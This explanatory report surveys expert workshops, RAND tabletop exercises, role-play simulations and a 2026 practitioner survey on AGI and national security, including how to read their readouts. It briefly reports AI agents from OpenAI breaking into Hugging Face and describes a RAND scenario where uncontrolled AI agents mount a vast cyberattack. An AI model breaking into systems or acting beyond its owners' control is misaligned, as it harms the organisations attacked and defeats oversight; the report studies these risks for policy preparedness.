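# What expert meetings on AGI and national security have agreed and disagreed on, 2023 to 2026

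## What these meetings and surveys are, and how to read their reports

Since 2023, think tanks, government bodies and AI companies have repeatedly brought defense officials and AI researchers together to discuss how very advanced AI would affect military power and national security. Most of these discussions are about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual work. The organizers usually publish a readout, an account of what participants said that mostly doesn't name who said it. Readouts are among the few public sources on how people who run or advise security agencies think about AGI. They rest on very different kinds of evidence, so a reader who treats them all alike will misread several.

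### Why the two groups began to meet

Security specialists were discussing AI before the current generation of models existed. In September 2018, Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, co-hosted a two-day workshop on AI and strategic stability for policymakers, scholars, technical experts and company representatives. *Assessing the Strategic Effects of Artificial Intelligence* (Gasser, Loss and Reddie, 2018) summarizes the workshop.

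AGI was slower to reach officials. Mitre and Predd of the research organization RAND write in *On the Geopolitics of AGI* that a decade ago few people expected to see it in their lifetimes. In *DoD & AGI Preparedness*, a talk published by the AI safety organization FAR.AI, the speaker recalled that many people, including some in the audience, had thought it dangerous to raise AGI with the government because doing so might hasten the risks they feared. The speaker thought that keeping quiet had been a mistake and had left many officials unaware that AGI might come soon.

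ChatGPT's release in November 2022 made that silence hard to keep up. Buchanan, Christenson and colleagues (2024) write in *Techno-Optimism, Geopolitics, and the Future of AI*, their summary of a later Livermore workshop, that the release and the growing usefulness of language models were forcing a rethink of AI's military uses. The workshop's first stated aim was to improve shared understanding between technology developers and security experts. Two years later, the organizers of a large survey still saw a gap. In their foreword to the results, *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026), a retired air force general and a think-tank director described the national conversation about AI as "breathless in industry, ponderous in government".

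AI researchers and defense specialists each have knowledge the other group lacks. AI researchers know what current models can do, where they fail and what it takes to train a better one. Private companies hold much of that knowledge, which is why *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, 2023) argued that efforts to reduce mistrust between states over AI would have to include people outside government. Defense specialists know how armed forces buy equipment and train operators, and what a rival is likely to read as a threat. The Livermore participants gave an example of what happens when one kind of knowledge is missing. An analyst imagines a hostile group using AI with some related technology and announces a new danger, without asking who would operate the system, what data it would use and what it would be for.

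### The main terms

AGI has no agreed definition, and the one above is the plainest of several. A system that could do the work of a tax lawyer, a chip designer and a staff officer would meet it, but a program that plays perfect chess and does nothing else would not. Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario*, note that some definitions require an AI to perform every intellectual task a person can, while others depend on how quickly it could progress to superhuman ability. Perry World House's *The Future of Artificial Intelligence Governance and International Politics*, an account of a University of Pennsylvania conference, adds another criterion, the ability to improve itself.

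The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026) reports three more versions from speakers at a single forum in the US Capitol. They described mental labor limited in supply only by computing power, a "deception machine" that leaves governments unsure for the long term which information to trust, and a system that automates AI research.

Because these definitions differ, two groups can agree that AGI may arrive by 2030 while expecting different events. A model that equaled experts in most desk work but could not improve its own design would be AGI in the plain sense but not by Perry World House's definition. RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI* lists getting past such disagreements over definitions among its aims, which suggests that the disputes have taken up a lot of meeting time.

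Compute means the specialized chips, data centers and electricity used to train and run AI models. Buchanan and colleagues cite the reported $100 million cost of training OpenAI's GPT-4 to explain why so few states and companies could compete at the front of the field.

A first-mover advantage is any benefit from reaching a capability before rivals, whether temporary or permanent. If one country's AI learns to find hidden flaws in software six months before anyone else's, the country can repair its own networks and break into others' until its rivals catch up. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes a RAND exercise in which players wanted the government to be able to judge quickly whether AGI would bring a lasting first-mover advantage.

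A decisive advantage is a much larger lead, big enough for one state to impose its will on a rival great power. A country would have one if it could disable all of a rival's nuclear weapons before the rival could fire any. Being first is not enough, since the United States was the only nuclear power from 1945 to 1949 and still could not dictate terms to the Soviet Union. The term is also used more loosely. When Buchanan and colleagues describe China as seeking a "clear decisive advantage in AI", they mean a lead in the technology, which may or may not be enough to settle a conflict.

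A software-only advantage is a lead in AI models and what they can do through computers, without new weapons, factories or forces. A state might have the world's best models for planning supply routes and entering enemy networks, but still have the same ships, missiles and drones as the year before. Experts have disagreed most persistently over whether such an advantage could ever be decisive.

### Workshops, exercises and surveys

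At a workshop, participants listen to presentations and debate in one room or in small groups, and the organizers then write up what they heard. Many workshops follow the Chatham House Rule, under which participants may repeat what they heard but may not identify the speaker or anyone else who attended. The rule makes it easier for serving officials to speak frankly, but it also means that readers of the report can't tell whether a confident claim about next year's models came from an engineer or a diplomat.

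Organizers can heavily shape a workshop report. *AI National Security Scenarios*, by Cass-Beggs and da Mota, reports on a one-day workshop in Ottawa. They adapted the long central part, on possible AI futures, from a background paper that participants received in advance, and put the summary of the discussion in an appendix. They invited participants to comment on a draft, and state that the final text does not necessarily reflect everyone's views. The Federation of American Scientists calls part of its account of the Capitol forum a "curated interpretation", and drew its policy options from both the panels and its own later analysis. A workshop report is good evidence that someone made an argument and that the organizers thought it worth keeping, but poor evidence of how many participants believed it.

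A tabletop exercise is a guided discussion in which participants play decision-makers facing an invented crisis. RAND ran or helped to run every exercise in the table below. Girven, who works on its "Day After AGI" series, counted 52 runs of nine scenarios and more than 1,400 player hours in about a year. That is about 27 player hours a run, roughly equivalent to 13 people playing for two hours.

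Smith and colleagues describe the procedure. Ten to 16 players, who need no preparation, act as senior US officials advising the president, and a facilitator plays the National Security Advisor. In the first turn, an expert briefs the players on a crisis 12 to 18 months in the future. They ask questions, discuss courses of action that their imaginary staffs have drawn up, and recommend a response. In the second turn, the crisis changes, usually for the worse, and they decide again and review their first choice. A note-taker records the discussion. RAND analysts who watched the games then compare the notes from several runs and identify the issues that decisions depended on, along with the capabilities and plans that players wished they had. Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026) report on a scenario from the same series in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario*. Shamir,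 van Soest and colleagues (2026) used the method with senior officials in three European countries, as reported in *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*.

An exercise shows how people reason once they have accepted a premise, but it cannot show that the premise is likely, because the designers supplied it. In the scenario that Smith and colleagues describe, players learn in the second turn that uncontrolled AI agents are behind a cyberattack, so their responses are evidence about preparedness but not about how likely such an attack is.

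Who the players were also affects how to read a report. Across the four runs of that scenario, analysts from RAND and other research organizations filled 33 of the 50 places. One run consisted entirely of current and former officials, while another had only one among its twelve players. "Participants" is accurate for all of these groups, but they are often not the cabinet members a reader might imagine.

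A survey puts the same questions to everyone and counts the answers. The Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, began its survey because there was little empirical research on how security professionals see AGI, according to its *AI Risk Barometer* page. *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* (Mauro, 2026) quotes a forecasting researcher who said her own institute had found this group very difficult to reach. The survey team got 111 of them to answer more than 70 questions.

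Tkeshelashvili and colleagues report 31 findings from counted answers and 27 from open-ended ones. The open-ended findings resemble a workshop summary, since analysts read the free text and decided what its themes were. Some of the percentages cover only the people who answered a particular pair of questions. All of them describe opinions, and long service in defense or diplomacy does not make someone a good forecaster of AI research. Tkeshelashvili pointed out at the launch that the survey closed right before AI agents from OpenAI broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, so the answers do not reflect that incident.

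Survey figures can also become less accurate when people repeat them. At the launch of *AI and the Future of National Security*, a contributor said that 70 percent of respondents thought AI already raises the risk of biological weapons. The Institute for Security and Technology's own summary puts that share at 33 percent. The 70 percent figure also includes respondents who expect AI to raise the risk within two or three years.

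### The main cases

The table lists the main cases. If organizers did not publish an event's date, the table gives the date of the readout. The European exercises involve open-weight models, which anyone with suitable hardware can download and run.

| Organizer | Date | Format | Participants | Question put | Readout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab | Published August 2023 | Workshop | AI labs, government, academia, civil society; no headcount published | Which measures could lower the risks that AI models pose to international security? | Shoker and colleagues |
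| Center for Global Security Research, Livermore | 17–18 January 2024 | Workshop | Over 50, from policy, military, technical and academic bodies in the US and allied countries | How might AI and the security environment shape each other? | Buchanan and colleagues |
| Centre for International Governance Innovation and Canada's Privy Council Office | 26 March 2025 | Workshop | About 30 security officials, AI researchers and industry representatives | What would five different AI futures mean for security by 2030? | Cass-Beggs and da Mota |
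| RAND, "Robot Insurgency" | From spring 2025, four runs | Exercise | 11 to 14 per run; officials, former officials and analysts | How should the US respond to a vast cyberattack that turns out to come from uncontrolled AI agents? | Smith and colleagues |
| RAND, "Two Moonshots" | Published October 2025, six runs | Exercise | Ten to 16 per run in the series format | How should the US respond to a Chinese crash program for AGI, and then to a US company's claim to have reached it? | Predd and colleagues |
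| Federation of American Scientists with the Future of Life Institute | 18 September 2025 | Workshop (forum) | About 80, from government, security bodies, academia, industry and civil society | What risks could AGI bring, and which preparations make sense whatever the timing? | Federation of American Scientists |
| RAND, "Viral Uplift" | Published 2026 | Exercise | Ten to 16 per run in the series format | How should the US prepare for AI that could aid biological misuse? | Shenk and colleagues |
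| Institute for Security and Technology with the Future of Life Institute | 30 April–15 July 2026 | Survey | 111, of whom 87 percent had served in the US government | How do practitioners weigh the risks and benefits of advanced AI? | Tkeshelashvili and colleagues |
| RAND Europe, the UK AI Security Institute and Mila | Published July 2026, three runs | Exercise | 15 to 20 senior officials each in Germany, the Netherlands and France | How should a cabinet respond when criminals exploit a state-backed AI model, and an equally capable open-weight rival then appears? | Shamir and colleagues |

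### How strong is an agreement?

Nearly every readout contains a claim that people agreed on something. It helps to sort these claims by the kind of record behind them.

The best-documented kind of agreement is a counted majority, in which a known number of people answered one question and more than half gave the same answer. The count also lets readers see how many people did not give that answer. For example, 54 percent of the survey's respondents expect AI to raise the risk of escalation between the United States and China, which means nearly half did not say this.

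A theme that recurs across separate runs of an exercise with different players ranks below that. Smith and colleagues write that players in all four runs wanted ways to shut down infected machines, and that only two groups discussed how the public would react. One persuasive person is unlikely to be the reason four groups wanted the same thing. But all four heard much the same briefing and chose from much the same list of options, which explains some of the repetition.

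The least informative way to report agreement is with a phrase alone. The Federation of American Scientists' account uses a typical one, "participants broadly agreed", and Buchanan and colleagues write of "the sense of the group". Neither account gives a count, so either phrase could describe near unanimity or a few people nodding while the rest kept quiet. The Livermore summary also uses "panelists agreed", which is narrower still because it may cover only the handful of people on one panel at a meeting of more than 50.

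A poorly documented claim may still be true, and a counted majority can be wrong about the future. Better documentation also doesn't correct for how organizers chose their participants. RAND started with officials whose offices already dealt with AI policy, then added other security agencies, people whom invitees recommended, and policymakers who had shown an interest in AI. More than 93 percent of the survey's respondents had worked on AI policy, risk or strategy. People who consider AGI a distraction had less reason to take part, so wide agreement that the subject deserves attention is to be expected. Some organizers and funders also appear more than once in the table, so readouts that agree do not always represent independent groups.

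## The first workshops and race simulations, 2023 to 2024

The earliest of the main cases was a workshop on keeping AI from starting a war by accident. OpenAI's Geopolitics Team and the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab, a research group at the University of California, held the workshop and published its proceedings in August 2023. It covered confidence-building measures, which are steps that rival states take to make their behavior more predictable to each other. For example, governments have set up direct telephone lines for crises and invited foreign observers to military exercises that might otherwise look like preparations for an attack. Most such measures are voluntary, and a state can drop one more easily than it can leave a treaty.

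The proceedings have 23 authors, ten of whom worked for the AI companies OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Hugging Face. Most of the others came from Berkeley or think tanks, including the Institute for Security and Technology, which later ran the 2026 survey. People from government also attended, but no author lists a government agency as an employer, and some participants chose to stay anonymous. The proceedings are therefore better evidence of what AI companies and policy researchers were willing to propose than of what any government would accept.

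### What the 2023 workshop proposed

The participants took measures that states already use for weapons and adapted them to foundation models, which are large models that developers train on vast amounts of data and can then adjust for many tasks. The table lists the proposals that Shoker and colleagues describe and the main difficulty they raise about each.

| Measure | How it would work | Main difficulty |
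|---|---|---|
| Crisis hotlines | Rival governments call each other to establish who or what caused an escalation | A state may not answer: China's military refused a US call during the spy balloon crisis of February 2023 |
| Incident sharing | Companies or states report accidents and near misses to a common database | Nobody had settled what counts as an incident, or why anyone would report one accurately |
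| System cards | Developers publish a model's intended uses, limits and test results | Outsiders struggle to check the claims, and rivals have reasons to exaggerate or hide what their models can do |
| Content provenance and watermarks | Embedded marks or cryptographic records show where a piece of content came from | People can remove watermarks, or add them to genuine content |
| Joint red teaming and tabletop exercises | Parties probe a model for dangerous behavior together, or rehearse a crisis | Such events are hard to organize where trust is low |
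| Dataset and evaluation sharing | Companies pool examples of requests that a model should refuse, and tests of whether it does | The law restricts some weapons-related information, and refusals cover only dangers that someone has already found |

The proposals to share tests and datasets rest on the argument by Shoker and colleagues that making a model more capable and making it safer are separate lines of work, so a company can publish its safety research without helping rivals build stronger models. The ability to produce information about nuclear physics is a capability, for example, while refusing to give details of bomb-building is a safety measure. The separation is less clean in practice. Shoker and colleagues acknowledge that red teaming a foundation model often means discovering what it can do, and a list of a rival model's dangerous capabilities would be useful intelligence.

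In discussing how states would use large models, participants mostly considered tools that help people make decisions. A model might summarize surveillance data, retrieve intelligence reports or help a commander choose between options. Participants worried that an officer under pressure would trust a wrong answer. Their main example was from 1988, when the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 civilians. The ship's Aegis air-defense system had wrongly identified the aircraft as military. The commander of a nearby ship, the USS Sides, correctly concluded that it was civilian, but kept quiet because he trusted Aegis more than his own judgment. The paper relies on cases like this from older technology because, as it acknowledges, the risks from foundation models were still "nascent or empirically unconfirmed".

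Shoker and colleagues also concluded that hardware controls, such as those on chips, would probably not be enough to prevent misuse. Governments that want to restrict AI tend to restrict hardware because software spreads easily and is hard to monitor. But training methods improve, and people who own no advanced chips can rent a model online or download an open one and adapt it. Shoker and colleagues added that denying a state new technology does not affect how it uses the technology it already has.

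The workshop did not settle who would run any of these schemes. Two breakout groups independently suggested something like the International Atomic Energy Agency, though the workshop paper calls that analogy potentially problematic. Participants also suggested that countries could get access to shared data and testing facilities in return for accepting monitoring. The United States and China, whose participation matters most, might value this reward least because they already have plenty of data.

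In March 2024, four of the workshop's organizers made a narrower proposal in *New Tools Are Needed to Address the Risks Posed by AI-Military Integration* (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, 2024), which concentrated on exchanging the results of red teaming and model evaluations. They thought that states were very unlikely to accept a code of conduct without a scientific baseline, and that states could bluff about their AI if it wasn't tested. They cited as a precedent the exchange of missile-launch data between the United States and Russia, which Russia continued after it invaded Ukraine. Neither publication could show whether governments wanted such measures. In July 2024 the UN Institute for Disarmament Research published a report on that question, with states' views from a workshop and a survey on which measures would be acceptable.

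### The Livermore workshop, panel by panel

The January 2024 workshop at Lawrence Livermore covered a wider range of topics, from chip manufacturing to submarine warfare. The summary by Buchanan and colleagues does not separate developers' views from security experts', so readers can tell which questions were disputed but not whether the two professions took different sides.

The first of the seven panels dealt with the pace of progress. Panelists agreed that AI would become a general-purpose technology, in use almost everywhere, sooner than first expected. They were less certain how long the rapid growth would last. It might continue into the 2030s before slowing, but chipmakers were approaching the limits of how small they could make components, and training was using more and more electricity and money. Panelists concluded that a few nations and companies would probably keep control of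 the most advanced models. They also warned that no owner could count on staying ahead as open models improved. Both statements can be true if the leaders keep advancing and everyone else follows after a delay. The length of that delay is then what matters for security, and the summary does not estimate it.

The second panel's discussion of Russia and China dealt largely with whether armed forces could use AI at all. Panelists saw little sign that Russia had integrated it well in Ukraine, where its efforts with uncrewed vehicles, command systems and cyber operations had limited success. They rated China higher because its government can order rapid adoption and its military can draw on civilian investment. But they thought Russia, China and the United States were all short of skilled people and struggling to fit AI into their operations. Participants also distrusted the usual rankings of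 countries by total patents, papers, doctorates or dollars, because these totals can mislead and the Chinese government has a motive to inflate its own. If they were right, nobody had a good way to test a claim that one country was ahead.

The third panel asked whether AI would let new groups wage war. Its members saw ways it might, but found an obstacle to each. AI surveillance takes a lot of computing power and had shown only middling precision. An algorithm may perform worse than expected in a fast-changing conflict. Data are abundant, but the kind needed to train a targeting system is scarce. Panelists took small and middle-sized states more seriously. Iran had become a major exporter of drones and Turkey a leading builder, which suggested that a country could gain a lot from technology that others had pioneered.

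The panel on allies thought the United States was moving faster than its partners could, and that secrecy widened the gap. Classification and regulations made it hard for most allies to join the Pentagon's Replicator Initiative, a program to put AI and autonomous vehicles into service. Panelists worried that China might exploit such gaps to keep the allies from agreeing on a common policy, though they thought laws and defense industries would adapt in time.

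The fifth panel, on competition, was asked, among other things, "Is winning possible?" According to Buchanan and colleagues, participants thought that talk of winning or losing AI was more likely to confuse than to clarify. They considered a US monopoly out of reach because companies such as France's Mistral would release open models whatever Washington did. They also saw Chinese leaders warming to open models as a way around US export controls. The panel thought the United States could gain a lasting advantage by shaping international standards, a much more modest goal than the military dominance that later meetings debated.

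The workshop's most surprising agreement came from the panelists on nuclear weapons, who concluded that AI competition, and the use of AI in nuclear command and control, posed "little risk to stability". They stressed that no current system could launch a weapon on its own. But they also said AI could upset the balance if it made missiles or submarines much easier to find, because a state might then fear losing its weapons in a first strike. They added that false information generated by language models could mislead leaders in a crisis. Their reassurance is more convincing for the low-risk uses they listed, such as sorting sensor data and predicting maintenance needs, than for finding submarines. They did argue that such a search might fail, because AI should also help states hide weapons, perhaps with decoys that copy a submarine's sound, and because signals travel poorly through salt water.

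The final panel agreed that governments should regulate early and revise their rules often. Participants thought existing law could help, since someone who uses a language model to plan a chemical attack must still make and release the chemical, and will probably commit detectable crimes along the way. They disagreed most about open models. Some argued that terrorists or hostile states would abuse them. Others replied that models good enough for many kinds of malicious use would be available anyway, and that a ban would hold back work on defenses.

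Almost every panel discussed military usefulness, and the summary was cautious overall about language models. Buchanan and colleagues call it premature to name immediate national-security uses for them. In their view, false outputs and attacks that corrupt a model's instructions or training data would keep the US government from building the models into its missions. Participants expected more from AI in science and technology, and noted that it was already helping to look after the nuclear stockpile. Two months later, Shoker and colleagues' 2024 article listed tasks that large models could take on, including target selection, automated cyber operations and a role in nuclear command and control. The article, two of whose authors worked at OpenAI, describes what models can do, while the Livermore summary is about whether an agency could rely on them.

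### Intelligence Rising: acting out a race

Both workshops relied on participants' predictions of what rivals would do. Researchers, several of them at Cambridge and Oxford, had instead been asking players to play the rivals. Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) describe 43 games of Intelligence Rising, a role-playing simulation of a race to advanced AI, which they ran between September 2020 and July 2024. No government or military body appears on their list of clients, though they class three clients only as "other", so the games are a poor guide to how defense officials think. But the games show what people do when they have to make decisions in a race, which a panel discussion cannot.

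The game grew out of free-form sessions. Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox (2019), in *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play*, report more than 30 events with between three and 70 participants. Players took roles such as president or chief executive and could attempt almost anything, and a facilitator decided what happened, sometimes using random numbers. Each turn represented a year or two. One game, with three players as the presidents of the United States, China and the European Union, ended in 2035 with 17.1 percent unemployment and reports that someone had built AGI. Sources in the game were between 25 and 75 percent confident that it was safe.

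Free-form games were hard to compare, so the designers added rules. The 2019 version has eight roles: a president and a defense chief for each of the United States and China, and a chief executive and an AI laboratory head for each of Alphabet and Tencent. Players negotiate in every turn and then choose public and private actions. Research follows a technology tree, in which players must reach earlier technologies before trying for later ones. Each organization has a limited supply of AI "talent" and rolls one die for each unit it commits to a project. A company with five units might roll three dice for a research breakthrough and two for a product to sell, and it can do either in secret. A score called "world chaos" tracks global instability, including harm from AI.

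By the time of the 2024 paper, the standard game had four teams, representing two states and two technology companies. *Intelligence Rising*, a page from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), describes some teams as elected officials with their AI advisers and others as chief executives with their executive teams. The game defines AGI as an "agentic goal-driven system", which emphasizes pursuing goals and makes no comparison with human abilities.

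### Player choices and built-in rules

Gruetzemacher and colleagues report 12 patterns that recurred across the games, and for most they identify the rule behind the pattern. This openness is valuable because designers can easily mistake the assumptions they built into a game for discoveries.

Of the patterns seen in the game, racing depends most on the rules. The game starts from conditions that resemble a race among states and companies, and Avin and colleagues explain that they made talent scarce to explore competition. The designers also made technology advance faster than they expected it to in reality. Players who begin as rivals, with too few resources and too little time, will probably hurry. Their hurrying is weak evidence about real governments, which can also decide whether to enter a race at all.

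The evidence from agreements is more mixed. Every turn includes time to negotiate, so teams predictably made deals. Some then broke them, which the option of acting in secret made easier. But teams that had promised restraint could have kept their word, so defection is better evidence about the players than racing is. In the real world, defection would depend heavily on the chance of getting caught, which the designers' rules and the facilitator's rulings largely set in the game.

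Teams also stole model weights, the trained parameters of an AI model, which let a thief run the model without paying to train it. The attempts show that people in a close race soon think of theft. The success rate in the game does not measure how well real laboratories guard their models.

The 2024 paper also covers struggles over computing power and Taiwan, whose factories make most of the world's advanced chips. In this case, some evidence suggests that the idea did not come only from the structured rules. Players in the earlier free-form games, who could try whatever they liked, had already invested in AI hardware and interfered with it. The designers, however, chose talent as the scarce resource in their 2019 rules.

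The most striking result Gruetzemacher and colleagues report is that no team delayed deploying a system because of safety concerns. The game's rapid pace discouraged delay, since a team that pauses falls further behind when rivals are advancing quickly, and so did the absence of real danger. But one purpose of the game is to make players aware of catastrophic risks from AI, so they had more reason than most people to consider holding back.

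Researchers could separate the effects of the rules from those of the players by running similar groups with and without secret actions, or with slower progress, and comparing what they did. This check is more important because the same people designed the game, ran it and wrote up its lessons. Avin and colleagues cite research in which people who acted out the parties to a conflict predicted the real decisions much better than people who only imagined themselves in those roles. But those conflicts had known outcomes, and no one can yet check a game about AGI against real events.

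Sunnylands' *Disruptive Geopolitical Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reports that senior security officials and technology executives took part in a simulation and crisis exercise at a retreat with RAND that December. RAND's later series of simulations had similar participants handle a single crisis instead of a race lasting many simulated years.

### What these groups left out

Neither workshop report discusses the kind of AI agent that matters most now, one that receives a goal and then works alone for hours or days, choosing its own steps. Participants talked about autonomy mainly in weapons. The 2023 group discussed a drone that may have attacked people in Libya without human control, and the nuclear panel at Livermore discussed autonomous launch. In both cases the issue was whether a machine should fire without a person's approval. An agent that moves through computer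 networks for a week raises other questions, such as whether its owner knows what it is doing.

Intelligence Rising came closer, since its version of AGI pursues goals by definition. But its four teams, which developed AI systems and chose to deploy them, all represented governments or companies rather than an AI with its own aims.

Agents would also weaken several of the measures proposed in 2023. A hotline helps most when the government answering it knows what its own systems have done. System cards rely on tests, and Shoker and colleagues' 2024 article acknowledges that red teaming and evaluations depend on watching how a model behaves "when prompted by a human". An agent on a long task reaches situations that testers did not think to set up.

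The 2023 workshop had also excluded cyber risks, on the grounds that the subject deserved its own forum. In 2026, agents from OpenAI, which had co-hosted the workshop, broke into Hugging Face.

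## RAND's Two Moonshots exercise: a Chinese AGI program and a US company's claim

In December 2023, a month before the Livermore workshop, RAND launched an initiative to work out how the US government should respond if AGI emerged. Its leaders, Mitre and Predd, accepted that the timing and consequences were uncertain, but they treated AGI as technically credible because a government that wrongly assumed otherwise would have no ideas ready. RAND's "Day After AGI" games start from the same assumption, so players who doubt that AGI is near still have to advise the president on a crisis caused by AGI or the prospect of it.

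The Livermore participants thought that talk of winning or losing AI mostly caused confusion. Players in Two Moonshots, the first scenario in the series that RAND reported on, could not avoid such talk because they had to decide how much it would matter if China reached AGI first.

### The "Day After" method

The format is at least 30 years old. *Strategic Information Warfare* (Molander, Riddile and Wilson, 1996) describes how RAND adapted it in 1995 to study attacks on computer networks. Earlier studies had applied it to the spread of nuclear weapons. Then as now, many of the officials who took part knew little about the technology and had few past cases to learn from.

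Smith and colleagues say RAND returned to the format for AGI because the effects of AGI could be so large, and are so hard to specify, that the US government will probably make policy for them during crises rather than mainly in advance. If so, one useful way to prepare is to put people through an invented crisis and note what they lack.

In the standard two-hour version, players act as the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the president's cabinet-level advisers on security. Each player represents the interests of an assigned post but does not have to imitate the person who holds it. For example, someone playing the treasury secretary might point out the cost to banks and then support a measure that the real Treasury would resist. Other groups in the series skip the government roles and draw on their own experience. Some groups also try "backcasting", working backward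 from the crisis to see what could have prevented it or limited the damage.

RAND sets its crises in the near future because AI is improving so quickly. Unless the scenario specifies a change, players assume that politics, foreign relations and technical weaknesses are the same as today. They don't have to learn an invented world, so they can play without preparation. But the assumption is awkward for a game about AGI, because players have to imagine that AI has advanced enormously while the networks it runs on and the governments that use it have hardly changed.

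Note-takers record three kinds of things:

- An issue is a judgment that a decision depends on, such as whether a company's claim about its model is true.
- A capability is something the government would need to have ready, such as a team that can test an unfamiliar model within days.
- A playbook is a plan written in advance, such as one that settles who contacts the company and what they may offer it.

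RAND treats each of these as something that could be worked on now. An unresolved issue suggests research or intelligence gathering that could begin before a crisis, and the government could fund a missing capability or write a missing playbook. The note-takers also record needs that a discussion only implies. If players kept asking how a model had performed on independent tests and nobody could tell them, the notes could list model testing as a needed capability even if no player had proposed it. The findings therefore depend partly on how the note-takers interpreted the discussion.

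The games are short, so RAND can repeat them often. Girven had counted 52 runs by October 2025, about six per scenario, so the six runs of Two Moonshots were typical. RAND now puts the total in the hundreds on its *"Day After" AGI Games* page. *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* (Shenk, Girven and colleagues, 2026) pools 26 games about AI's effects on jobs and society, run between April 2025 and May 2026.

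The total measures activity more than evidence. RAND runs the games partly to train policymakers, executives and foreign partners, and Girven says their goal is preparedness rather than prediction. A game can prepare its players well without producing findings that others can use.

### Turn one: a program to reach AGI in a year

In the first turn, players learn that US intelligence agencies believe the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. That is 2,000 times the reported cost of training GPT-4, although a national program would also have to pay for buildings, chips and staff.

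In Girven's shorter account, China announces the program, while in Predd and colleagues' account the players learn of it from intelligence reports, which is a harder situation to judge. A government may announce a program to impress its rivals or its own public. A secret decision is less likely to be for show, but the agencies might have misread it, and the president might be unable to discuss it openly without revealing how the agencies learned of it.

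The players' main difficulty was that a decision to spend money is weak evidence that the spending will work. Predd and colleagues point out that the 12-month timeline made sense only if AGI was close enough to reach with a year of heavy spending, a technical claim that nobody had stated outright. If the remaining obstacles were scientific ones that money could not quickly remove, China might spend the $200 billion and get better models and new data centers but no AGI.

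The United States would lose most of the 12 months it had to respond if it dismissed a Chinese program that was going to succeed. If it instead reacted with alarm to one that was going to fail, it might start the race it feared and give Chinese leaders who had doubted their own timetable a reason to press on.

Players also debated how exactly the United States would be harmed if China developed AGI first. Different harms call for different defenses, and officials can plan for a specific harm much more easily than for a general fear of falling behind. If the main worry were that Chinese AI would find flaws in US networks, for example, the government could start repairing those networks at once, whatever happened to the Chinese program.

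### Turn two: a company asks for help

In the second turn, a leading US AI company tells the government that its model has crossed a performance threshold that the company claims represents AGI. The company asks for direct government support.

The company's model might meet the threshold without being AGI. If the threshold were a score on professional exams, for example, a model could beat human experts on every exam and still fail at a project that takes a person three weeks, because it strays from the goal or fails to detect its own mistakes. The company also has a reason to overstate its result, since it is asking for help. To check the claim, the government would need access to the model, staff who know how to test it, and tests that the company had not chosen or prepared for.

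None of this is possible with a Chinese program. US officials cannot ask to examine the model, so they would have to infer its quality from chip purchases, electricity use, published research and espionage. The Livermore participants had already distrusted rankings of national AI strength that relied on such indirect evidence.

Players wanted the government to build up the staff and skills to understand leading AI work at home and abroad. Girven's list of themes that recurred across the six runs begins with credible technical verification and also includes rapid analysis of AI threats and the ability to act quickly. Outside the games, CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, similarly recommended that the government find a technically sophisticated way to track the inputs to AGI and the performance of leading models.

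The company's request also showed that officials had no settled way of dealing with a private firm in this position. Players called for a framework for cooperation between the government and AI companies as the technology grew more powerful. Without one, the two sides would have to negotiate during the crisis over matters such as who may use the model, who guards it and what the public gets for its money. The company would have the advantage because it would know far more than the officials about what it was selling.

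### What was holding the companies back?

Players disagreed about what was limiting AI companies' progress, so they also disagreed about what help would be worth giving. They often recommended investing capital and relaxing energy regulations. They also saw opportunities to give AI laboratories data they could not otherwise get, including other organizations' proprietary data and classified government files.

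Each kind of help works only if it removes the obstacle the company actually faces. More money does little for a company whose finished data center is waiting for a grid connection, and a company that has enough electricity but can't get enough chips gains little from looser energy rules. The government would have to know which problem a company had, and it would probably learn this mainly from the company itself.

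The remedies also take different amounts of time. New power plants and transmission lines usually take years, so lighter regulation might make little difference in a race that the scenario's Chinese program hoped to finish in 12 months. It would make more sense in a longer race, or for a company that already had a capable model and needed electricity to run thousands of copies. Data can be shared much faster, but a model trained on classified files might reveal their contents to someone without clearance, and a thief who copied the model might obtain some of the secrets too.

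Capital, energy and data can all help the United States go faster. Some players disagreed with their colleagues about whether it should, which engineering advice could not settle.

### How beliefs about being first changed the advice

Players in Two Moonshots disagreed most sharply about whether the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage. Those who expected one recommended a more aggressive response, which would have required bypassing the government's usual procedures.

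They presumably reasoned that if the winner keeps its lead for good, the loser never gets a second chance. Almost any measure to avoid losing then seems justified, and a six-month review is itself a danger. If the lead lasts only until the rival catches up, perhaps a year later, coming second would still hurt, but the country could recover, and risking a war to save a few months would look reckless.

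Predd and colleagues found that players' views on this point affected how seriously they considered options that would help US AI development but might undermine stability with China. Stability here means that neither country sees a reason to attack first, either in general or in a crisis. A secret US crash program might be one such option. It could speed up American laboratories, but if Beijing discovered it, Chinese leaders might conclude that they had only months left to act.

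The belief that the winner will stay ahead forever can be dangerous even if it is false, because two governments that both hold it have reason to rush and to consider sabotage. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, see an all-out race driven by this expectation as a serious risk to US security. They propose making the US AI sector more resilient, an idea they draw from the developments that steadied the Cold War nuclear rivalry. Another RAND report models the players' dilemma mathematically, with each side weighing the perceived benefit of being first against the perceived risks when it decides whether to speed up.

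Players also differed over whether to worry more about China or about AI itself. Those more worried about falling behind China than about threats to humanity wanted to hold back Chinese progress or speed up American progress. Those who stressed safety were drawn to actions that might give up some of the US lead in return for an entente with China, an understanding short of an alliance. They argued that this would better protect people in the long run.

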